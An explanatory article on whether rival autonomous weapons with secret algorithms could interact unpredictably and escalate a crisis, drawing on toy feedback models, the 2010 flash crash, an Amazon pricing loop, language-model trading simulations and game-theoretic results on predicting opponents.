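# Unpredictable interaction between rival autonomous weapons that run secret algorithms

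## What is the worry about rival autonomous weapons meeting?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Several militaries are working towards such weapons, and they keep the software secret from one another. Since at least 2013, some computer scientists, roboticists and arms-control researchers have argued that this makes it impossible to know in advance what two opposing systems will do when they meet, and that the result might start or widen a war. They see this danger as separate from the better-known concerns about civilian deaths and legal responsibility.

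Suppose two states on either side of a strait are in a political crisis. Each keeps a few dozen armed drones over the water, and their patrols overlap. Engineers on each side have spent months testing their swarm against decoys and imitation opponents, but neither team has seen the other's code. A northern drone drops out with a motor fault, and its neighbours close up to fill the gap. The southern software may not respond to this movement, or it may classify it as the start of an attack. If it does classify it as an attack, the southern drones manoeuvre in reply, and the northern software has to classify a movement that its designers never tested. The officers in charge may have a few seconds to work out what is happening.

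Each drone runs an onboard algorithm, a hand-written or trained program that turns sensor data into action. The two swarms' joint behaviour, meaning what they do together, may not resemble what either did in its own trials, because the other swarm was absent. When a drone mistakes a bus for a tank, one system has failed, and its owner can reduce that risk with more thorough testing. In the strait, both owners may have tested their own swarms well without learning how the two would behave together.

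### Which weapons the worry concerns

The definition of an autonomous weapon above follows the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. States have not agreed on an international definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, noted in March. Writers also routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

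The border between autonomous weapons and older technology is also blurred. Armed forces have long had defensive guns and missiles that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile or mortar shell without a human making the decision. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, call these systems automatic rather than autonomous. They stand in one place or ride on a ship or trailer, fire at objects, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. Autonomous systems would operate for long periods in open and changing surroundings, attack buildings, individuals or vehicles with people inside, and perhaps learn as they went. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge a wide grey area between the two, with a weapon that automatically fires back at the source of incoming fire in the middle.

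Weapons that follow fixed rules are much easier to predict than weapons whose algorithms are trained on examples. Even without the code, a rival can make a fair guess at what triggers a fixed-rule defensive gun, such as a fast object approaching within a certain range. A trained algorithm has no such written rule, so even its makers may be unable to say what triggers it. If it keeps learning after deployment, its behavior may also drift from what they observed in testing.

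US policy draws a similar line. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if later changes to its algorithms take it outside what the officials approved. Supervised systems are exempt from the senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attack, or protect deployed drones against other hardware. On a plain reading, the drone exemption could cover a US swarm's armed escorts in the strait if an operator was supervising them.

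That 2023 text took effect on 25 January of that year and replaced the 2012 original. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary out of concern that a rapid rewrite might compress testing and curtail human judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September. Late that month, Tan (2026), relaying the Washington Post for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported that the government had still not published a new version. None had become public by early December, so on the public record the 2023 directive remains in force. An unpublished revision is conceivable, since the Pentagon rewrote its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, as Bloomberg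 journalists revealed in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The 2023 directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that anyone can meet that standard when, as in the strait, the adversary is another algorithm that the testers have never seen. On the last day of UN talks in September 2026, according to Tan, US and Russian delegates had clauses struck from a draft text, including a similar requirement that such weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.

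Fully autonomous weapons are still rare in the field, if they are used at all. Drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but in a typical mission a human commander still decides whether to attack, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper judges that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, though a later passage says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Many drones in the war do carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported in November.

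A drone that steers itself into a target a person has chosen does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, so the meeting of two fully autonomous swarms remains largely a forecast, though it may not for long. The revised US targeting doctrine raises the possibility that the speed of war will require "completely autonomous systems", although the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not now select or strike targets on its own. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, which is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

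### From a question in 2013 to an argument about stability

In 2013 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-profit body of scientists, ethicists and lawyers, issued a call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The 272 signatories came from 37 countries and included the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Just Security's *Scientists from 37 Countries Call for Ban on Autonomous Lethal Targeting*, published the same day, summarised the call's three reasons. One was that complex systems built by different countries might interact in unstable and dangerous ways. The other two concerned individual weapons, which might blur human responsibility for killing and fail to respect the laws of war.

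*Scientists call for a ban*, from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that the signatories asked how devices controlled by complex algorithms would interact. They warned of "unstable and unpredictable behavior" that could start or escalate conflicts or harm civilians. Many of them knew first-hand how complicated software misbehaves, which gives the warning some weight. But the warning was only about what could happen, and an argument about war still needed someone to explain how odd behaviour between machines would bring states closer to fighting.

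Altmann and Sauer elaborated on the question in 2017. Both belong to the committee that organised the 2013 call, and their article ends by recommending a ban, so the question and its best-known elaboration come from the same circle. They reason that a human operator delays a weapon by up to a few seconds for transmission and perhaps minutes for deliberation. Removing the operator therefore gives a side an edge over one that keeps its operators, and Altmann and Sauer expect militaries to follow that incentive until software alone governs the fastest exchanges. They argue that the nature of military conflict rules out testing such encounters beforehand, and that no one can work through all the possible outcomes. They conclude that when swarms are close together in a crisis, a false sign of attack could be enough to set off escalation, without the human double-check that might have caught the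 error.

They add that the mechanism operates only when both sides have autonomous weapons, a condition that people who repeat the argument sometimes leave out.

Altmann and Sauer treat this as a problem of stability, a term from nuclear strategy. They take their definitions from a 1985 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical matters. The report describes two kinds of stability.

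Arms-race stability depends on how likely one side's deployments are to set off further build-ups. In the 1985 wording, a deployment is destabilising if it is likely to lead the other side to deploy something in response, and if that response is likely to push the first side to a still higher level.

Crisis stability is the degree to which the forces that two sides already have give neither a reason to strike first in a crisis. The Office of Technology Assessment defined it more narrowly, as the degree to which the characteristics of strategic forces might reduce incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. It singled out weapons that add an incentive to attack quickly, before there is much time to collect reliable information and weigh the options. Altmann and Sauer extend the idea to conventional forces, with support from the treaty that limited those forces in Europe after the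 Cold War. The treaty's preamble states the aim of eliminating the capability for surprise attack.

Arms races and the pressure to strike first can each make the other worse. The Cold War arms race produced missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. These made a first strike more frightening, which added to the pressure to launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads would land. Fear of a first strike also added to the arms race by encouraging each side to put missiles on nuclear submarines. But the pressure to strike first can arise without an arms race, since two states could build swarms at a fixed, agreed pace and still end up with forces that reward whoever shoots first.

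The 1985 definition of crisis stability doesn't neatly fit the drones over the strait, because it concerns leaders' incentives, and two swarms that blunder into a firefight aren't acting on any leader's incentive. The firefight could instead cause escalation, which is a move from peace to war or, within a war, to a higher level of violence. Altmann and Sauer treat crisis instability and escalation under one heading. The two are connected because governments can anticipate an accident. A government that expects its swarm to lose an accidental exchange may see a reason to strike before one happens, or it may equally see a reason to pull the swarm back.

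### Four claims that often travel as one

Eckersley (2018) makes the usual argument briefly in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Eckersley argues that the greatest risk of military AI is that interactions between deployed systems, above all between those of opposing nations, would be "impossible to model", and infers a serious risk of accidental war "as a result". That inference needs more support, because an interaction that nobody can model may also end harmlessly, for example with drones circling until their batteries run down.

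Arguments of this sort combine up to four claims:

1. Nobody can predict the joint behaviour of rival autonomous weapons.
2. Secrecy about the algorithms is the reason.
3. The result would be escalation.
4. Secrecy hides whether an arms race in such weapons is stable.

The joint behaviour of rival weapons could be unpredictable even if neither side kept its algorithms secret. Eckersley noted in passing that interactions can also defy modelling among the systems a single military deploys over time, even though the owner has all the code. Altmann and Sauer base their case on the impossibility of testing the encounter or working through its outcomes, not on secrecy. They discuss secrecy later in their article, where they judge that no state would let inspectors read its weapon software. The distinction matters in practice because disclosure would remedy secrecy, but two governments could publish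 everything and be little better off if the obstacle is complexity.

The claim that secrecy is why each side fails to predict the other's weapons assumes that prediction does fail. A weaker claim is that each side would predict better if it could read the other's code. That could be true even where prediction is already good enough for practical purposes, for instance because one side has watched the other's patrols for a year.

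Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict even if both sides knew exactly how they would behave. If each weapon were publicly known to answer every shot with two, the exchange of fire would predictably grow. Altmann and Sauer also describe a route to war in which no algorithm does anything unexpected. They argue that swarms would be cheap, would spare the attacker's own soldiers and would be hard to defend against, which together give a government a motive for a deliberate first strike.

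The claim about arms races concerns what each government can learn about the other's build-up, so it could hold even if the weapons never met. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical from outside because the difference can be a software setting. A rival who counts airframes therefore learns little about how much autonomy the other side has. Governments may then build weapons to counter what they imagine the other side has. But secrecy about the state of a race does not show that the race is unstable, and a race can escalate even when both sides are fully informed.

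## How can two systems that each work as designed produce an outcome neither side foresaw?

Two programs can each do what their owners intended and still produce a result that neither owner wanted. This only requires that one program's output become the other's input. Engineers call this link coupling, and they call it tight when it leaves little time or slack for anyone to step in. In the strait, the swarms are coupled through their sensors, because each reacts to the movements it detects in the other.

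Writers on autonomous weapons mostly take their examples of unforeseen interactions from commerce. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a 2020 law journal article, Leys knew of no case in which two opposing weapons had set each other off. Leys relied instead on the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and on a book price on Amazon, which is simple enough to work out on paper.

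### A book about flies

In spring 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen watched the page over the following days and worked out the cause.

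The sellers of the two new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were established, had thousands of ratings, and let software set their prices. Once a day, profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. UPI (2011) reported the same two multipliers.

Both rules are reasonable. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to sell it for slightly less than anyone else. Bordeebook probably had no copy. It could list one anyway, trust its ratings to attract a buyer, and buy a copy elsewhere to fill the order, which would require a substantial markup.

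Multiplying the two factors gives 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684, so each full round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At one round a day, a $100 book would reach about $11,600 after 20 days, since 1.2684²⁰ ≈ 116. On 18 April the price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's. From there, the same two rules would have brought the price back to $23.7 million in about 51 days.

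Whether the prices rise or fall depends only on the product of the two sellers' price multipliers. If bordeebook's markup had been below about 0.17 per cent, that product would have been less than 1 and both prices would have gradually fallen.

Each seller at first knew only its own factor, and profnath would not have found the problem through ordinary testing. Its software makes one small cut and stops if a competitor's price is fixed, and lowers the price by about a third of a per cent per round if it faces a copy of itself. Bordeebook could have caught the fault by testing its rule against a copy, because the two would have raised the price by 61 per cent a round.

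However, either seller could have worked out the other's multiplier, because Amazon displayed every price. Eisen recovered both multipliers by reloading a web page. Even without knowing each other's rule, the sellers could have stopped the climb by setting a ceiling on the price. Eisen noted that neither program had a sanity check of that kind.

### The same arithmetic between two patrols

The same calculation applies to the strait if distance replaces price. A system's response ratio is the size of its move divided by the size of the rival move it is responding to. Suppose the northern software has a response ratio *a* of 0.8, so that when southern drones move 100 metres closer, northern drones move 80 metres closer. If the southern software has a ratio *b*, a southern move of 100 metres prompts a northern move of 100*a* metres, which prompts a southern move of 100*ab* metres. After *n*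 rounds, the southern move is 100(*ab*)ⁿ metres. The moves shrink towards zero if *ab* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

If *b* is 1.2, the product is 0.96 and the exchange dies out, but if *b* is 1.3, the product is 1.04 and the exchange grows. The northern engineers know only their own ratio, 0.8, so they cannot tell which will happen.

| Product of the two ratios | Size of move after 5 rounds (start = 1) | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
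|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (*b* = 1.2) | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 1.04 (*b* = 1.3) | 1.22 | 2.19 | 7.11 |
| 1.268 (the booksellers) | 3.28 | 116 | about 146,000 |

A value of 0.8 looks cautious to the northern engineers, since every answer is weaker than the move that provoked it. It also passes the obvious test of two swarms that both run the northern software. Their product is 0.64, so any disturbance between them shrinks to about a tenth within five rounds. Exchanges grow when *b* exceeds 1.25, and northern intelligence might have to estimate *b* to within a few per cent to know whether the rival is above that threshold. Watching the start of an encounter would not help much. After five rounds the fading exchange is down by 18 per cent and the growing one is up by 22 per cent, a difference that wind and sensor noise could hide.

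The north could lower its own ratio, *a*. If its analysts are confident that no rival answers with more than twice what it sees, any *a* below 0.5 is safe. But no ratio above zero is safe against every possible *b*, and a swarm that barely reacts is a poor defence against a real attack.

### Thresholds, delays and larger numbers

Real software seldom responds in strict proportion. It may ignore small movements, which lets a fading exchange end, but beyond some threshold it may take a different kind of action, such as opening fire.

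A firing threshold can lead one side to fire even when the product is below 1 and the exchange would otherwise die out. Suppose *b* is 1.2, so that the product is 0.96, and the northern software treats any approach of more than 110 metres as an attack. A northern drone drifts 100 metres. The southern drones' first response is to advance 120 metres, which exceeds the threshold, so the north fires.

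Delay can do harm even when both sides only want to keep their distance. Suppose each swarm is programmed to hold a set gap and, at every step, corrects 110 per cent of the error it measures. This works well against a stationary ship, where an error of 100 metres shrinks to 10 and then to 1. It also works between two such swarms if they take turns.

Now suppose both swarms act on the same reading, before either has detected the other's correction. The gap is 100 metres too wide, so each swarm closes by 110 metres, which makes the gap 120 metres too narrow. Each then backs off by 132 metres, which makes it 144 metres too wide. The error grows by a fifth at every step, even though both swarms run identical software that contains no hostile instructions.

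The number of participants also matters. Eisen remarked that even stranger things could happen with more than two sellers, and the same applies to drones. If each drone responds to every other drone's last move with one 0.1 times as large, a pair settles almost at once. In a group of *n*, each drone adds up *n* − 1 such responses, so the group multiplies a shared movement by 0.1(*n* − 1) at each step. The movement shrinks in a group of ten, where the factor is 0.9, but grows in a group of twelve, where it is 1.1. A trial with ten drones could therefore go smoothly and a deployment with twelve go wrong, even though the code is the same.

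These are toy models, useful mainly for showing which details an owner would need to know. Real drones run out of room, fuel and ammunition long before an exchange can escalate as far as the price of that book did. The 2010 crash had several of the same features at once, in a system that handled real money.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, its price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes and then rebounded. Share prices also fell and rebounded. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion in market value was briefly lost, CNNMoney (2010) reported.

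In September 2010, staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. According to the report, worries about European government debt had unsettled traders all day, and by 2:30 pm the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

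At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to target 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. When the same company had made a comparable sale earlier, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

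The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell at great speed and avoid holding large positions for long. According to the staff report, they built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume. The sell algorithm was set to sell a share of the volume, so it sold faster as volume rose. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

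A volume target makes sense if high volume means plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from fast traders passing the same contracts around. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy fell to less than 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

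The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a feedback loop in which selling raised the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. A 9 per cent response to volume looks harmless, and the selling could feed on itself only if each contract sold set off more than about 11 contracts of trading (0.09 × 11.1 ≈ 1). Whoever chose the 9 per cent could not control how much trading each sale set off, because that depended on how many times other firms' programs would resell a contract.

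At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the pause starts when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a preset range, which was then six index points either way for the E-Mini. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completes no trades until it reopens with an auction. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to climb. The sell algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose quickly, so its rule alone did not determine which way the market went.

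A second crisis was starting in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some firms withdrew completely because they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder bids that nobody had meant to honour. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled them.

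### The dispute over what caused it

The best evidence that the machines were working as designed comes from Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-Mini trade, including the accounts on each side, for the day of the crash and the three days before. During the crash, high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices as they had on the earlier days. That pattern did change for the slower intermediaries that the study classes as market makers. An early draft by the same researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but did make prices more volatile.

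In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders with no intention of completing them. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the full record of orders, millisecond by millisecond, and judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and such orders had almost no measurable effect on later prices. They thought the large sale and the nervous market were enough to explain the crash.

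However, they could not rule out Sarao's orders, because some firm's algorithm might have been monitoring distant orders of that kind. Outside analysts have no access to the specifications of the algorithms that were trading that day.

Even the pause's role is uncertain. Preliminary slides from that May (SEC and CFTC, 2010) dated the start of the rebound to the pause. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large index fund had been arriving later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Aldrich and colleagues offered the preliminary idea that traders may have come back because they could finally tell which prices were stale.

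In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen point to a failure of arbitrage, the buying and selling that normally keeps prices in line across exchanges. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary, the first shares to show this breakdown were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive.

These explanations are partly compatible, and most of them involve a large automated sale into a thin market. The investigators had complete trading records and interviews with many of the firms, yet researchers were still arguing about the causes years later. After a clash in the strait, each government would have less evidence, because it would hold its own swarm's logs and little of the other's.

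### Newer experiments with trading software

In a simulation, researchers can see every participant and rerun the same day. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, built a simulated market in which language models traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. They set the asset's true value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As the language models' share of the trading grew, the price followed the true value more closely.

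The researchers then gave every trader the same false commentary that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When the same language models that had just steadied the market did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

Ross and colleagues explain this by the difference between independent and shared errors. If *N* traders each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ². As *N* grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, leaving ρσ², the variance from shared errors. In a separate experiment with seven models and 64 trading scenarios, this shared variance was 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. More capable models made more similar errors, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.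 Ross and colleagues leave open whether this holds outside finance, but if it held for weapons, two rivals with separate suppliers might still misread the same event in the same way.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, recreated a crash the size of the 2010 one in a simulated market. Adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, without any attacker. The modern US circuit breaker, which pauses trading in a share after a large price move, never triggered in 300 runs in which agents reacted to a fake headline. An automatic halt and hard loss limits, both outside the language model, removed the extra damage. A safety mechanism can evidently miss a kind of joint failure that its designers did not anticipate.

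Two systems can also settle undramatically into a pattern that nobody designed. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers whose software estimates demand from their own past prices and sales, often without accounting for competitors. These sellers can end up charging more than they would under normal competition, even though they don't communicate or punish each other for undercutting. Rival swarms might likewise settle into a stable pattern, such as keeping a wide distance from each other.

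It is unclear how closely these simulations resemble real markets. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) found no studies of how large numbers of AI traders affect a market, and recommended treating simulations as a source of hypotheses. In April 2026, a Bank of England committee judged that finance's use of AI agents did not yet pose a risk to the whole system, though the risk might rise quickly (CNA, *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*). In November, one of its members, Jonathan Hall, warned that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

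### Secrecy and complexity are different obstacles

The booksellers and the simulated markets surprised people for different reasons. Each bookseller's rule was a single multiplication, so either seller could easily have predicted the whole episode if they had told each other their multipliers. They didn't foresee it because neither knew the other's rule. That makes it a case of secrecy, though neither seller tried hard to keep its rule secret.

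Ross and colleagues, by contrast, wrote the rules of their market themselves, including the traders, the shocks, the false commentary and the price formula. They still had to run the simulation to learn how large the error would be. This is an example of complexity, where people know the rules or have the code but cannot work out the result without running the system.

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that as a weapon system becomes more complex, the possible interactions within it and with its surroundings become too many to verify. Forty drones that each choose among five manoeuvres have 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, possible joint moves at a single step. Engineers don't need to check every joint move, because most differ in ways that don't matter, and they can sample the rest. But sampling may miss a rare combination that matters, and if the drones learn as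 they operate, their joint path may be chaotic.

We can tell the obstacles apart by imagining a neutral team that has both sides' code and plenty of computing time. For the two patrols with fixed response ratios, the team would only need to multiply two numbers. For two large swarms with trained software, it would have to run many simulated encounters, and it might conclude that three in a hundred end in shooting but be unable to predict which ones. Knowing that frequency would still be very useful to a government deciding whether to send its swarm out.

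In practice each obstacle makes the other worse. Scharre expects that competitors will not share their algorithms, so a northern engineer has to guess the southern code to simulate the encounter. If that code has ten unknown settings with ten plausible values each, there are ten billion possible opponents to test against. The flash crash posed both problems too. Aldrich and colleagues list the missing specifications of the trading algorithms and, separately, the difficulty of untangling many causes interacting at once.

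### How far the comparison with markets goes

The market cases show that systems following their instructions can together produce a result that no one intended and that ordinary tests of each system would miss. The cases don't show how often this happens. Aldrich and colleagues described the 2010 crash as unique in the history of American share trading. Smaller flash crashes have followed, but automated traders interact every working day, usually without a crash. The 2010 crash alone is therefore not evidence that rival swarms will probably clash.

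Weapons are also coupled more loosely than trading algorithms in some ways. Every trader in the E-Mini reads the same price, and every trade can move it. Two drone swarms share no such number. Each reacts only to what its own sensors detect of the other, and either government can weaken the coupling by keeping its drones farther away. Drones are also slower than markets, since thousands of trades can take place in the seconds a drone needs to turn around. And a patrol of 30 drones can send at most 30, whereas a price has no natural ceiling. Slow movement and distance offer much less protection when the weapons are missiles already in flight or software that jams radios.

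In other respects, the comparison with automated trading understates the danger. Trading algorithms interact every day, while rival swarms may first meet in a crisis. In 2010 the exchange could pause all E-Mini trading because every trade passed through its computers, but no one has that control over both sides in a war. Exchanges also cancelled the worst trades that evening, whereas military losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

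Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous system by how much damage it can do before a person can correct it. By that measure the booksellers' loop was trivial, because although it probably ran for weeks, no buyer is known to have paid $23.7 million for the book. Two armed swarms with the same flaw could do lasting harm before their operators realised anything was wrong.

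## Can one side learn the other's rules by watching it?

Michael Eisen worked out both booksellers' pricing rules by reloading a web page for a few days. In the best case, northern analysts in the strait can do the same with radar tracks of southern patrols, and can guarantee a limit on the number of mistakes they make while they learn. The limit is harder to guarantee if the southern software is also forecasting the north, and it offers little protection against behaviour that the south holds back until war.

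### The favourable case

Suppose the southern software is deterministic, so the same history of events always produces the same move, and the north has a list of every program the south could be running. Before each southern move, the north can run every program still on the list and predict the move that most of them choose. Once it sees the real move, it deletes every program that chose something else.

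Each wrong prediction at least halves the list. The north keeps only the programs that output the move the south actually made. At least as many programs output the move the north predicted, and the north deletes all of those, so at most half the list remains. The true program is never deleted, so the list always contains at least one program. A list that starts with *N* programs therefore allows at most log₂ *N* errors, however many times the two sides meet.

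In game theory, a game is a situation where each side's result depends on both sides' moves. If each side has three moves, there are nine possible outcomes. The north doesn't know how the southern software rates these outcomes, but assumes that it scores each one as bad, neutral or good, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 possible sets of scores. The north also considers 1,000 candidate strategies, which are rules for choosing a move given the scores and the history so far. Pairing each set of scores with each strategy gives 19,683,000 hypotheses. This number is between 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) and 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million), so the north will make at most 24 errors.

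An ordinary computer could run this vote. Doubling the list raises the ceiling on errors by only one, so the ten billion possible opponents in the earlier example would lead to at most 33 errors. The ceiling becomes useless for large trained programs. If the north knows only that the southern software is a neural network whose weights fill one megabyte, or eight million bits, the ceiling is eight million errors.

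Twenty-four wrong predictions would hardly matter to a bookseller, but if each one led to the loss of a drone, a patrol of 30 would be down to six by the time its software had identified the enemy's program. That is the worst case, and the typical case is milder. If the remaining programs always split evenly among the three moves, each observation cuts the list to a third, whether or not the prediction was right, and the north finds the true program after about 16 moves and 10 errors.

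The ceiling limits how many errors the north makes but not when it makes them, which is a bigger problem. If two programs fly identical patrols and differ only in how they react to gunfire, both will stay on the list until shots are fired. The north could predict every southern turn for a year and then be wrong about how the south reacts to the first shot.

The method also depends on the list containing the true program, and on the north knowing what the southern sensors reported. If a southern drone turns because of a radio message that the north didn't intercept, the turn will seem to contradict the true program, and a single such mistake can lead the north to delete that program. The north could instead lower a program's score each time it fails to match the drone's behavior, but it would then learn more slowly.

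### When the rival is predicting too

The majority vote still works when the southern program reacts to the north, as long as that program is on the list. Problems arise when both sides forecast each other and act on their forecasts.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) analyses this question with the game of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each lay down a penny at the same time. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. In a military version, a southern drone would attack on the left or the right while a northern drone guarded one of those sides.

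Suppose B has been alternating, so A predicts tails and plays tails. If B is also a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Whenever both players base a definite move on a prediction, at least one of them has predicted wrongly, because otherwise the pennies would have to match and differ at once.

Suppose both sides use the majority vote, each with a list of 19,683,000 programs, and always play the best reply to their prediction. In every round, at least one side predicts wrongly, so after 49 rounds one side has made at least 25 errors. A side whose list contains the other's program can make at most 24. At least one list must therefore be missing the program the other side is running, however carefully that list was compiled.

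Players can avoid this problem by choosing at random. If the prize is always a dollar, both should play heads half the time, and each can then predict the other's odds but not the other's next choice. Foster and Young rule out this solution by changing the prizes. B now buys A an ice cream cone when both play heads and a milkshake when both play tails, while B can win a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes.

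A perfectly rational player randomises only when both moves have exactly the same expected value. Suppose B believes that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B will randomise only if

0.127 × *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 × *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 × *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 × *u*(buy shake),

where *u* is the value B puts on each outcome. The left side is what B expects from heads and the right side is what B expects from tails. B's forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far, so it can take only finitely many values at any point in the game. Tastes vary continuously, so the chance that B's tastes satisfy the equation exactly is zero. B therefore plays a definite move, A does too for the same reason, and one of them is wrong again.

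That argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead. The underlying game has two players with strictly opposed interests, and in every equilibrium each player uses each of its moves some of the time. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own.) Before play starts, a random draw adds a small amount to each payoff. Both players know the range of these amounts, but each sees only its own payoffs. They then play forever, each always maximising its expected payoff and forecasting the other's play only from the moves it has observed.

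A player learns to predict, by Foster and Young's definition, if

(1/*T*) Σ (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)² → 0 as the number of rounds *T* grows,

where *p*ₜ is the player's forecast of the rival's odds in round *t* and *q*ₜ is the rival's actual odds. Occasional bad forecasts are allowed if they become rare. Foster and Young prove that when the range of the random amounts is small enough, then for almost every draw of payoffs it is certain, in the sense of having probability one, that somebody never learns to predict. This is true of every learning method.

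The proof for patient players is roughly as follows. If both predicted well, neither could expect to win much, because their payoffs nearly cancel out in each round. A player who strongly favoured one move would give the other an easy gain, so both would have to keep randomising for many consecutive rounds. But randomising again requires an exact tie between options, which has probability zero.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. For finite games in general, with normally distributed errors in the payoffs, Foster and Young prove only that failure has some positive probability, which could be tiny. The theorem also does not show that both players fail.

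They also point out that an outside observer may see regular long-run averages even though the players cannot forecast each other. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a well-known puzzle about a bar that people want to visit only if it is less than, say, 60 per cent full. Average attendance settles at 60 per cent, but the swings around that average depend heavily on the details. Northern analysts might likewise know that southern drones approach from the left half the time but have no idea which side they will come from tonight.

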